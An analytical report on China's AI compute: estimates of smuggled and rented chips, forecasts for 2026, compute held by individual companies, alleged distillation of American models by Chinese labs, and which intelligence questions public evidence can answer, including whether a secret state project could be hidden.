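| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e | 90 percent range, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
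| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

The estimates differ more in the types of chips than in the number. Epoch AI assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. CNAS thought about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older A100s, but ChinaTalk counted every chip as a full H100e, which is why its own total for that year is 140,000 H100e instead of 103,000.

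Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 in two ways. The first starts with chips that allegedly left legal supply chains, corrects for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second follows CNAS in estimating how much Chinese vendors sell, and gives 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100e in the list of allegations. The Megaspeed figure is for chips missing from its known data centres, and these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI also had to guess the share of diverted chips that investigators detect, and it chose about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

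Epoch AI may have made its combined range too narrow by averaging random results from the two methods. Averaging tends to cancel out the methods' errors, but they share some evidence, including evidence about several of the same smugglers, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on indictments or interviews with vendors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. If it bought as many H100e per dollar as in the Supermicro case, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap could have an innocent cause, such as the two countries' customs officers classifying the same goods differently, but the figure also excludes servers smuggled through other countries.

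C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also traced diverted chips through trade records. It considers its count almost certainly too low, because the count covers six months of government records and includes only chips mentioned in them. Several hundred thousand smuggled H100e is therefore a fair estimate, but we can't tell from the evidence whether the true figure is 300,000 or a million.

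### Renting is even harder to count

Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated an upper limit. Chip companies had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier laboratories use and making some smaller adjustments gives the upper limit of about 9 million that anyone could rent.

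Chinese companies would reach that limit only if they rented every available chip, so it is far above any likely figure. King's lower limit, 670,000, comes from press reports of deals. She thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median of about a million allows for unreported deals.

Chinese companies can probably use the chips they rent overseas for large training runs. Moonshot reportedly used overseas chips for Kimi K3, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in Southeast Asia. Zakaria suggested that the delay in sending data over long distances probably rules out such training, but during training the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to Beijing matters little. One reader made this objection and suggested that Chinese limits on sending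 user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

If so, rented chips matter more to frontier models than their 36 percent share of ChinaTalk's total suggests, because many of the rented chips are Blackwells. Much of the stock inside China consists of H20s and older Ascends, which are less suitable for training the largest models.

### What 2026 has added

Grunewald also forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026, not counting rented chips. His central estimate was the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. That is about 800,000 H100e if a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, as the closely related B200 does. He expected 60 percent of the compute to come from legally imported H200s, 25 percent from Huawei's Ascends, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends illegally made abroad.

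The H200 forecast works out at about 480,000 chips. Nvidia had made around 250,000 for China by early March, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Nvidia then paused production while it waited for Beijing's approval, and its chief executive announced a restart later that month. Grunewald's figure was plausible because more than 400,000 H200s were potentially going to leading Chinese companies, but the number approved doesn't show how many arrived.

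Grunewald's Ascend forecast of about 200,000 H100e for the year was too low. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half alone, which come to 286,000 H100e even if each chip is worth only half an H100e. Like Patel and colleagues, Grunewald overestimated how much the memory shortage would limit Huawei.

According to ServerNews, an October IFP study estimated China's total at 4.6 million H100e, including rented and smuggled chips, and forecast 8.8 million in 2027. Rented compute would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million over that period, but this part of the forecast is doubtful because it predates the November rule. Excluding rented compute, the total would still rise from 3.6 million to 6 million.

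Even so, China's share of world compute could shrink. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Starting from ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e, China would need more than 9 million a year later to keep pace, which is more than IFP expects it to have even in 2027.

### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI puts all Chinese chip owners into one category. In September it began estimating how much compute individual developers use, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American companies and no Chinese ones. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 60 percent of ChinaTalk's total for China.

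For Chinese companies, the public figures are fragments:

| Company | Reported compute | Approximate H100e | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, May 2026 | Up to 20,000 | From a leaked transcript |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s rented in Japan | 35,000 | One contract |
| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s planned in Malaysia | 82,000 | One cluster |
| Meituan | 50,000 Chinese chips | 38,000 if all are Ascend 910Cs | Company claim |
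| Huawei | Data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | Huawei owns the chips, but others may use them |

The Tencent figure is from the Carnegie Endowment, and Meituan's claim is from Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The figures in the table add up to about 256,000 H100e, or 9 percent of ChinaTalk's national total.

Satellite images can help with large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines them with evidence about cooling equipment and chip supply to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre. But images don't show whose models run inside, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, think the site probably serves many users. Many Chinese sites are also missing from public databases, so Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the recorded capacity of Chinese systems as a lower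 bound.

The split between companies matters because a developer can train only on chips it controls or rents. If 140 companies shared 2.8 million H100e equally, each would have 20,000, as many as DeepSeek had in May, and like DeepSeek would need about 200 days to train a model with 800 billion active parameters. A company with a tenth of the total could do it in two weeks, assuming it could connect its chips efficiently, but the country would then depend far more on that one company.

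A supplier's share of China's current stock of compute doesn't measure how much China would lose without that supplier. Huawei's chips provide about a quarter of the compute in ChinaTalk's total, and they would keep running for some time if the company closed tomorrow. China would lose the chips Huawei would have made later, and that loss would grow each year until someone replaced them. Rented compute can disappear much faster, because a foreign owner can cut off a Chinese customer's access in a day.

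## How much do Chinese developers depend on American models?

Chinese developers train their models on answers from American models, and some describe this in their own papers. It is much less clear how much more slowly they would advance without those answers. The degree of dependence affects how critical each laboratory is. If a laboratory mostly copies, a rival with access to the same American model could soon replace it, and American companies could slow it by cutting off that access. A laboratory that develops its own methods is harder to replace or to slow from outside.

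### What an answer can teach

Distillation, strictly defined, trains a student model to match the probability its teacher gives to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that American companies don't reveal enough about their closed models for this. Chinese developers have to work with the text those models produce, so they collect good answers and train their own models to produce similar ones.

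CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes further uses of an American model: writing out its reasoning for the student to imitate, removing errors from a training set, and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is most valuable for hard tasks, because a short program can check a sum, but it takes a strong model to judge whether a student has correctly converted a large program into another programming language.

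Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to help train smaller Qwen models. These accounts are strong evidence because they come from the people who did the work, but they don't show how Alibaba trains its flagship models.

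Answers leave a lot out. They don't reveal how a teacher's layers work or how its developer kept a huge training run stable, so DeepSeek could not have found its attention compression by questioning Claude. Imitation also works poorly on long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that it passes on the teacher's answers but not the teacher's ability to recover from mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student gets 99 percent of steps right and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing 100 steps is

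0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

If the student could repair half its mistakes, its chance would be 61 percent.

Models learn to recover from mistakes largely through their own attempts during reinforcement learning. Interconnects points out that producing these attempts takes most of the compute and that another model's answers can't replace them. An American model can still grade the attempts, so reinforcement learning reduces the value of copying American models but doesn't eliminate it.

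### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The US government's most detailed accusation came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their joint advisory (listed as AA26-251A in WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory*, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accept that distillation is common but call it the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

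The table lists the allegations reported in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) alongside Anthropic's counts of exchanges. An exchange is a request to Claude and its answer. The counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The count for Alibaba covers 22 April to 5 June 2026 and comes from a letter that Reuters saw, as reported in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

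| Company | American models named | What the company allegedly wanted | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, legal and other specialist skills, for R1 and V3 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Claude (including Fable 5), GPT, Gemini | Programming, mathematics and reinforcement learning data, for Kimi K2 and K3 | Over 3.4 million |
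| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks, for Qwen | Over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and reinforcement learning data, for M2 | Over 13 million |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 | Programming and multi-step tasks, for Step 4 | – |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning | – |

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. According to SecureWorld, the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns. In government documents reviewed by Reuters, Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but does not tell companies to distil American models.

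The allegation about DeepSeek doesn't fully fit the models' release dates. DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by January 2025, but most of the American models on the agencies' list, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later, so they can't have helped to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may be referring to updates that DeepSeek released under the same names during 2025. Copying before the original releases is still possible, because the list also includes versions of GPT-4. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

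The dates are more consistent with the allegation about Kimi K3. K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* implies that Fable 5 was available before 12 June.

### From exchanges to training data

Anthropic's counts suggest that the companies differ greatly. MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, and Alibaba had more than the other three combined. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these rough totals:

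- **DeepSeek:** 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens
- **Moonshot:** 34 to 85 billion
- **MiniMax:** 130 to 325 billion
- **Alibaba:** 288 to 720 billion

Lambert, of Interconnects, helped build the American open-weight model Olmo 3. Its developers used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates good answers. By that standard, MiniMax and Alibaba collected enough to improve a model noticeably, if they used most of it. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's exchanges would have had a negligible effect. He may be underestimating the effect slightly, since the 3.75 billion tokens in those exchanges are more than half of the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

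Lambert also calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because the American company's chips generate the answers. The saving looks fairly small. ChinaTalk's demand estimate assumed 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour. At that rate, generating 400 billion tokens would take 500,000 H100-hours, or about a day on 20,000 chips. Even if a model as large as Claude ran at a tenth of that speed, it would take about ten days. Chinese developers probably want Claude's answers mainly because their own models can't generate equally good ones.

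OpenAI has made similar accusations but does not appear to have published comparable counts. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign but did not identify the company behind it, according to CNAS. All these figures cover only what the American companies detected and chose to disclose.

### The replies

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

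China's commerce ministry had already replied to the accusations about Kimi K3 in July, saying that the United States had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models themselves (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The American laboratory Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot lets anyone download K2.5, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and restricts the use of Claude's answers to train competitors. The White House makes a similar distinction. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended "legitimate" distillation in the same week that the administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws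 new AI line on China* (2026).

The ministry also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies. This argument is weak, because Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The ministry's claim that some Chinese models lead the world doesn't rule out copying either, because a model can surpass the one it learned from. Lambert thinks Anthropic's mid-sized Claude model once surpassed a larger one it had learned from.

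Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from its architecture. Outsiders can check part of this claim because Moonshot published the model's weights. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model Moonshot released the year before. The one new component closely resembles part of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The design is therefore mostly Moonshot's own. But a developer can train an original design on another model's answers, and outsiders can't tell from the weights where the training data came from.

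### Main reason or one factor?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS makes the best public case that Chinese developers depend on American models. It argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such large campaigns unless the campaigns helped. It also points out that China's market for training data from human experts is less developed, and quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, urging Chinese companies to stop relying on "shortcuts".

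This is good evidence that distillation is useful, but companies also use cheap inputs they could do without. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that Chinese laboratories could pay experts at home and choose American models because they cost less. Beren expects a complete cut-off to do little harm, since copied answers mainly give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 experiments showed that a model can learn to reason without worked examples, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils from other companies' models, so he has practical experience of the method and some interest in defending it.

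Small laboratories may need distillation more than large ones. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that companies such as Alibaba can use data from their other businesses instead. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found. The accusation doesn't refute the argument, because Alibaba may use American models' answers heavily without needing them as much as a smaller lab like Moonshot does.

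Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, citing distillation as another reason for them. But it also holds the usage logs, and it says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check the logs, and even complete logs would not show how much of the data a company collected went into a released model. The three agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' data, so their advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

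The Chinese laboratories want credit for their models, but others can test and adopt the methods they publish, as Meta's researchers did with CISPO. These methods are solid evidence of original work, though they reveal little about training data, which the laboratories rarely release.

This evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories developed much of their architecture and training methods themselves, and used answers from American models to improve post-training faster and more cheaply. They also depend on American research in ways that blocking accounts would not affect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and anyone can read much of that work.

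### The 5.6 million dollar training run

DeepSeek's best-known evidence of its own efficiency is the cost it reported for training V3. The company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months, according to Business Standard, and multiplied the time by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The chip-hours are plausible. DeepSeek reports training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and this takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could have done that in the reported time at about a third of their peak speed, which is reasonable for such a large run. The price per chip-hour is only an assumption, since DeepSeek has its own chips. At $4 an hour, the same run would cost $11.2 million.

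DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covers one successful training run of V3. DeepSeek's paper states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data (Fortune, 2025). The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* estimates that DeepSeek's 10,000 older A100 chips alone cost close to $80 million, about 14 times the reported figure. Many people nevertheless took $5.6 million as the cost of building a frontier model, and often attached it to R1, which needed further training after V3.

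The agencies call the figure misleading for another reason, namely that it omits the true cost of data from "malicious distillation". They give no cost of their own. If they mean the price of the answers, the amount was probably small. At Fable's current price of $50 per million output tokens, a high price for a model, even 3.75 billion tokens would cost

3,750 × $50 ≈ $190,000

That is about 3 percent of the reported cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek may have made many exchanges that Anthropic missed or that went to OpenAI, but it would have needed about 30 times as many tokens at that price to double the reported cost.

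The agencies may instead mean what American companies spent developing the models that wrote the answers. That cost is enormous, and a laboratory that learns from those models does avoid part of it. But it is not a cost of DeepSeek's training run, and nobody can say how much of it DeepSeek saved on V3 without knowing which answers it used. The stronger objection to the $5.6 million figure is still that it leaves out the research that made the run possible, as DeepSeek states in its own paper.

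### What happens when access closes

The cleanest test of this dependence would be to train the same model twice, with and without answers from American models, and compare the results. CNAS notes that outsiders lack the data to do this and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but their results may not apply to the largest models.

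Benchmark scores alone can't show how much Chinese developers depend on American models. Chinese models do relatively well at science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. This could be because developers copy American models, and science and programming skills may be easier to copy. It could also be because developers chose to use their scarce chips on the skills customers pay for.

American companies are now improving their defences, which should give a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on their models. Kratsios predicted in April 2026 that models built on such "fragile foundations" would prove unreliable as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Beren predicted the opposite. There is little evidence so far. One source partly blamed the defences for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, but the delay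 could have many causes.

The November rule on foreign compute complicates the test, because it could slow the same laboratories at the same time. Comparing different skills within one laboratory would help:

effect of blocked access ≈ slowdown in the skills it copied − slowdown in its other skills

Losing access to American models should mainly slow a laboratory's progress in the skills it was copying from them, whereas a chip shortage should slow progress in most skills. MiniMax is a good test case because Anthropic says it concentrated on copying programming and the use of software tools. If MiniMax's next models improve much more slowly at those tasks than at others, it is more likely that the company depends on American models. The effect might take several months to appear, since MiniMax can keep using answers it has already collected and can learn from other Chinese models that were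 trained on American ones.

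## What do intelligence analysts want to know, and what can public evidence answer?

American officials want to know what China's leading developers can do that they haven't yet shown, who controls them, and whether the state is running a frontier project of its own. Public evidence is most useful when there is a physical or legal trace to find, such as a building or a shareholding. It is much less useful for learning about intentions or anything a company keeps on its own computers.

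### What Washington has asked for

The White House made the broadest request in July 2025. Its AI plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI and two White House offices collect and share intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". It also recommends regularly comparing how far American and rival security services have adopted AI, checking foreign models for backdoors, and having intelligence officials help find where smugglers divert chips.

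In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said China aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. The AI section is about a page long and mentions China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, but it names no company. Officials with security clearances presumably get more detail, but the public version would hardly help anyone decide whether to grant a chip licence for Alibaba.

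U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) is more specific. It tells the National Security Agency to identify which parts of the AI supply chain would help a hostile state progress if it gained access to them. This is roughly the removal test in reverse, since it concerns what a rival would gain from one more input. The act also orders DeepSeek's app off national security systems, with exceptions for research, and has sections on identifying organisations that support the PLA and on a "mission manager" for China.

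Section 1535 of the same act set up a Pentagon committee to study the future of AI. The committee must examine rivals' progress, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence", as DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the bill. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

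The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has the most useful list of questions. The committee wants a written assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of advanced chips, chip-making tools or American model weights. The assessment should cover the recipient's dealings with China, the consequences if the technology is passed on, the likely military and surveillance uses, and how the agencies would check that the recipient meets the licence's conditions. Each question is tied to a decision and a deadline, which the other documents mostly lack.

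### The right lead, the wrong rival

Officials had a good estimate of the American lead before DeepSeek released R1. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence agencies, described it at a conference in June 2025. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials that the company was probably four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Mulligan said that nobody had expected a Chinese laboratory to catch up first, and called it a "jarring moment" for her company and the government, according to The Washington Times (2025).

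The briefing got the timing right but missed who would catch up, despite plenty of public evidence. DeepSeek had published its attention compression in May 2024. In November 2024 it let anyone try an early version of its reasoning model, two months before R1 came out. V3 followed in December. A small team reading Chinese technical papers could have put DeepSeek on a shortlist without any secret information.

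Watching DeepSeek alone would not have been enough either, because Moonshot announced a similar model on the same day as R1.

### Seven questions, graded

The table grades the seven main intelligence questions about China's developers by how well public evidence answers them. None gets an A, which would mean that public evidence usually settles the question. A grade of B means that it supports a good estimate, C that it answers only part of the question, and D that it reveals very little.

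| Question | Indicators | Best public source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a developer's unreleased models do? | Long gaps between releases, early tests under other names, staff remarks | The technical report on the next model, months later | D |
| Where are the largest clusters, and how big are they? | Cooling equipment, substations, tenders, chip orders | Satellite images combined with company filings | B |
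| Who can direct a company's research? | Voting rights, board seats, special shares | Company registers and prospectuses | C |
| Do the armed forces or security services use its models? | Contracts, joint papers, shared patents | PLA procurement notices | C |
| How well does it protect its model weights? | Known break-ins, security hiring | Security researchers' reports | D |
| What safety precautions does it take? | Published tests, written policies, behaviour of released models | Independent tests of published weights | C |
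| Is there a secret state project? | Power, chips, missing researchers, construction | Satellite images and estimates of the chip supply | D, or C if it is very large |

Several grades cover both something that public evidence shows well and something it shows poorly. Registers show who holds the votes at DeepSeek, which deserves a B, but not what officials say to Liang Wenfeng in private. Procurement notices show that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models, but usually not whether DeepSeek knows, and the military lists add little.

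The amount of compute a laboratory has puts a rough limit on how capable its unreleased models can be. A laboratory with 20,000 H100s would need about 200 days to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, so it can't have trained one in the past month unless it had chips nobody knew about. The limit is only rough because a better post-training method could greatly improve an existing model with little extra compute.

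The question about weights matters only for models whose developers keep them private, since anyone can download Kimi K3. Outsiders have little evidence about the private ones. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed on the internet, containing users' chats and secret keys. This showed carelessness with customer data, but a company can guard its weights more closely. Even in the United States, where reporters have much better access, the evidence is mostly interviews. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Gladstone AI, a consulting company, had concluded from interviews that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, but readers can't check that conclusion.

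### Turning a worry into a question

Officials often begin with a worry such as this one:

**Before:** "Is DeepSeek hiding how much computing power it has?"

No evidence could settle this. "Hiding" might mean lying or just not publishing, and any company has some chips that it hasn't announced. An analyst could turn it into something answerable:

**After:** "On 31 March 2027, will DeepSeek be able to use at least 100,000 H100e, owned or rented, in a single training run?"

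The new version has a date, a quantity and a threshold. The threshold is 100,000 H100e because that much compute could train a model with 800 billion active parameters in about 40 days, which would put DeepSeek in a different class. An official reviewing an application to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company might decide differently if DeepSeek had already passed that threshold.

The analyst can now list evidence that would change the answer, such as a new building in Inner Mongolia or a rental contract in a supplier's accounts. DeepSeek's next technical report might give the chip-hours and settle the question, at least in retrospect. The analyst's boss can then check the analyst's accuracy, which is impossible with the first version.

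Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis by American intelligence agencies and assigns probability ranges to the words they use to express their conclusions. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants to write the directive into law.

### One source, counted twice

Suppose that an analyst wants to know whether a certain laboratory has a large cluster it hasn't disclosed. The laboratory and all the numbers here are invented. The analyst starts with a prior, the probability before looking at any specific evidence, and then updates it:

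odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the cluster exists ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

The analyst thinks about one in ten comparable laboratories has such a cluster, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The analyst then receives three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Chance if the cluster exists | Chance if it does not | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
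| Prior | – | – | – | 10% |
| The laboratory advertises for engineers who have run more than 50,000 chips | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| A newspaper, citing an unnamed supplier, reports a cluster at a particular site | 40% | 10% | 4 | 47% |
| Satellite images of that site show too little cooling equipment | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 31% |

The job adverts are weak evidence for the cluster because an ambitious laboratory would place them anyway. The images only halve the odds, because the newspaper may have named the wrong site. Together the three ratios multiply the odds by 4, giving odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31 percent. The directive's term for that probability is "unlikely".

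Then a second newspaper publishes the same story. If the analyst treats it as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 again, they become 16 to 9, and the probability rises to 64 percent. The analyst would now call the cluster "likely", and a minister may hear that two newspapers have confirmed it.

But both reporters had spoken to the same supplier. Once the supplier has told the story to one reporter, the second article is about equally probable whether or not the cluster exists. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the probability should stay at about 31 percent. If the second reporter also saw an invoice, the article deserves some weight because of that invoice.

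Several outlets that reported travel limits for Chinese AI staff were relaying Bloomberg, so anyone who counted each headline as separate evidence would have been far too confident in the claim.

The prior matters just as much. With the same three pieces of evidence, an analyst who started at 30 percent would end at 63 percent, and one who started at 2 percent would end at 8 percent. Two analysts who disagree this much should probably compare their priors instead of continuing to debate the satellite images.

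### Could China hide a state project?

A secret state project here means an effort, hidden from the outside world and run or paid for by the government, to build a model well beyond anything Chinese companies have released. People who worry about this often have in mind the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

AI training runs are harder to identify from a distance than nuclear tests. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, China has tested nuclear weapons underground and taken steps to avoid detection, but a seismic station in Kazakhstan picked up one of its tests on 22 June 2020. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does every other job that the same chips do.

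How visible a project would be depends mainly on its size. The table compares two projects, with power and cost estimated from figures for a large Amazon data centre.

| | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 160 megawatts | about 1.6 gigawatts |
| Share of China's data centre capacity, end of 2025 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Share of AI compute inside China, October 2026 | 3% | 28% |
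| Cost | about $5 billion | about $50 billion |
| Time to train a model with 800 billion active parameters | 40 days | 4 days |

The smaller project would not show up in national electricity statistics, because a large aluminium smelter uses several times as much power. It would be harder to hide locally, because the site needs a substation, high-voltage lines and a way to get rid of 160 megawatts of heat. Putting everything inside a mountain would hide the building but not the power lines or the warm air. Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, so a site using them would need a larger power connection and give off more heat.

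The smaller project could go unnoticed in national chip estimates, because their uncertainty is at least ten times the number of chips the project needs. The larger project would take more than a quarter of the chips in the country. Companies would notice that their deliveries had stopped, and some would have to explain the shortfall to shareholders.

A chip shortage alone proves little, however. DeepSeek's shortage in May 2026 may mean that Beijing wasn't putting frontier AI first, or that a secret project was taking chips from everyone.

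New data centres are easy to find with a patient search. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published details of 207 AI data centres in China, with addresses, computing capacity and the main organisations behind each, according to The Washington Times. One of them, about 30 yards under the sea off Hainan, runs assistants based on DeepSeek's models, though nobody was hiding it.

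A building's purpose is much easier to hide, because the state could use an ordinary commercial site. If China Telecom or Alibaba reserved part of a known data centre for a classified customer, the site would look the same in satellite images as before.

**Missing researchers.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Analysts could make a similar inference today if dozens of leading researchers disappeared from author lists at about the same time. DeepSeek was still crediting its core team in 2026, so those researchers do not seem to have been moved to secret work.

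Looking for researchers who have stopped publishing has become less reliable, because AI researchers now stop for many ordinary reasons. Some join or start companies that keep their work private. A project trying to avoid notice could also let its staff go on publishing, or recruit new graduates whom foreign analysts don't know. In The Washington Times (2025), Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution called DeepSeek's home-grown staff an "early-warning indicator" for America. Such staff are also harder to track, because people who have never worked or published abroad leave fewer traces for outsiders.

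The order to start, the training method, the finished model and its test results are the most important parts of a secret AI project and the easiest to hide. A company could lend the state a computing cluster for 40 days and record the time as its own research. If China has a secret project, it more likely uses company clusters in this way than a hidden complex built somewhere remote.

Public evidence makes a project of a million H100e improbable. It would cost more than a third of what Rhodium expects all of China to spend on AI in 2026, and it would leave traces in too many places. Public evidence can't exclude a project of 100,000 H100e, but such a project would have to get well ahead of Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek with 3 percent of China's compute and without most of the country's best-known researchers. It could more plausibly adapt those companies' models for military or intelligence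 work, a separate concern that would also be worth knowing about.

### What developers do about safety

Chinese developers have made safety promises similar to those of American companies, but have published less about how they keep them. Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a policy on which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. In 2025, the American evaluator METR counted 12 companies with such policies, none of them Chinese.

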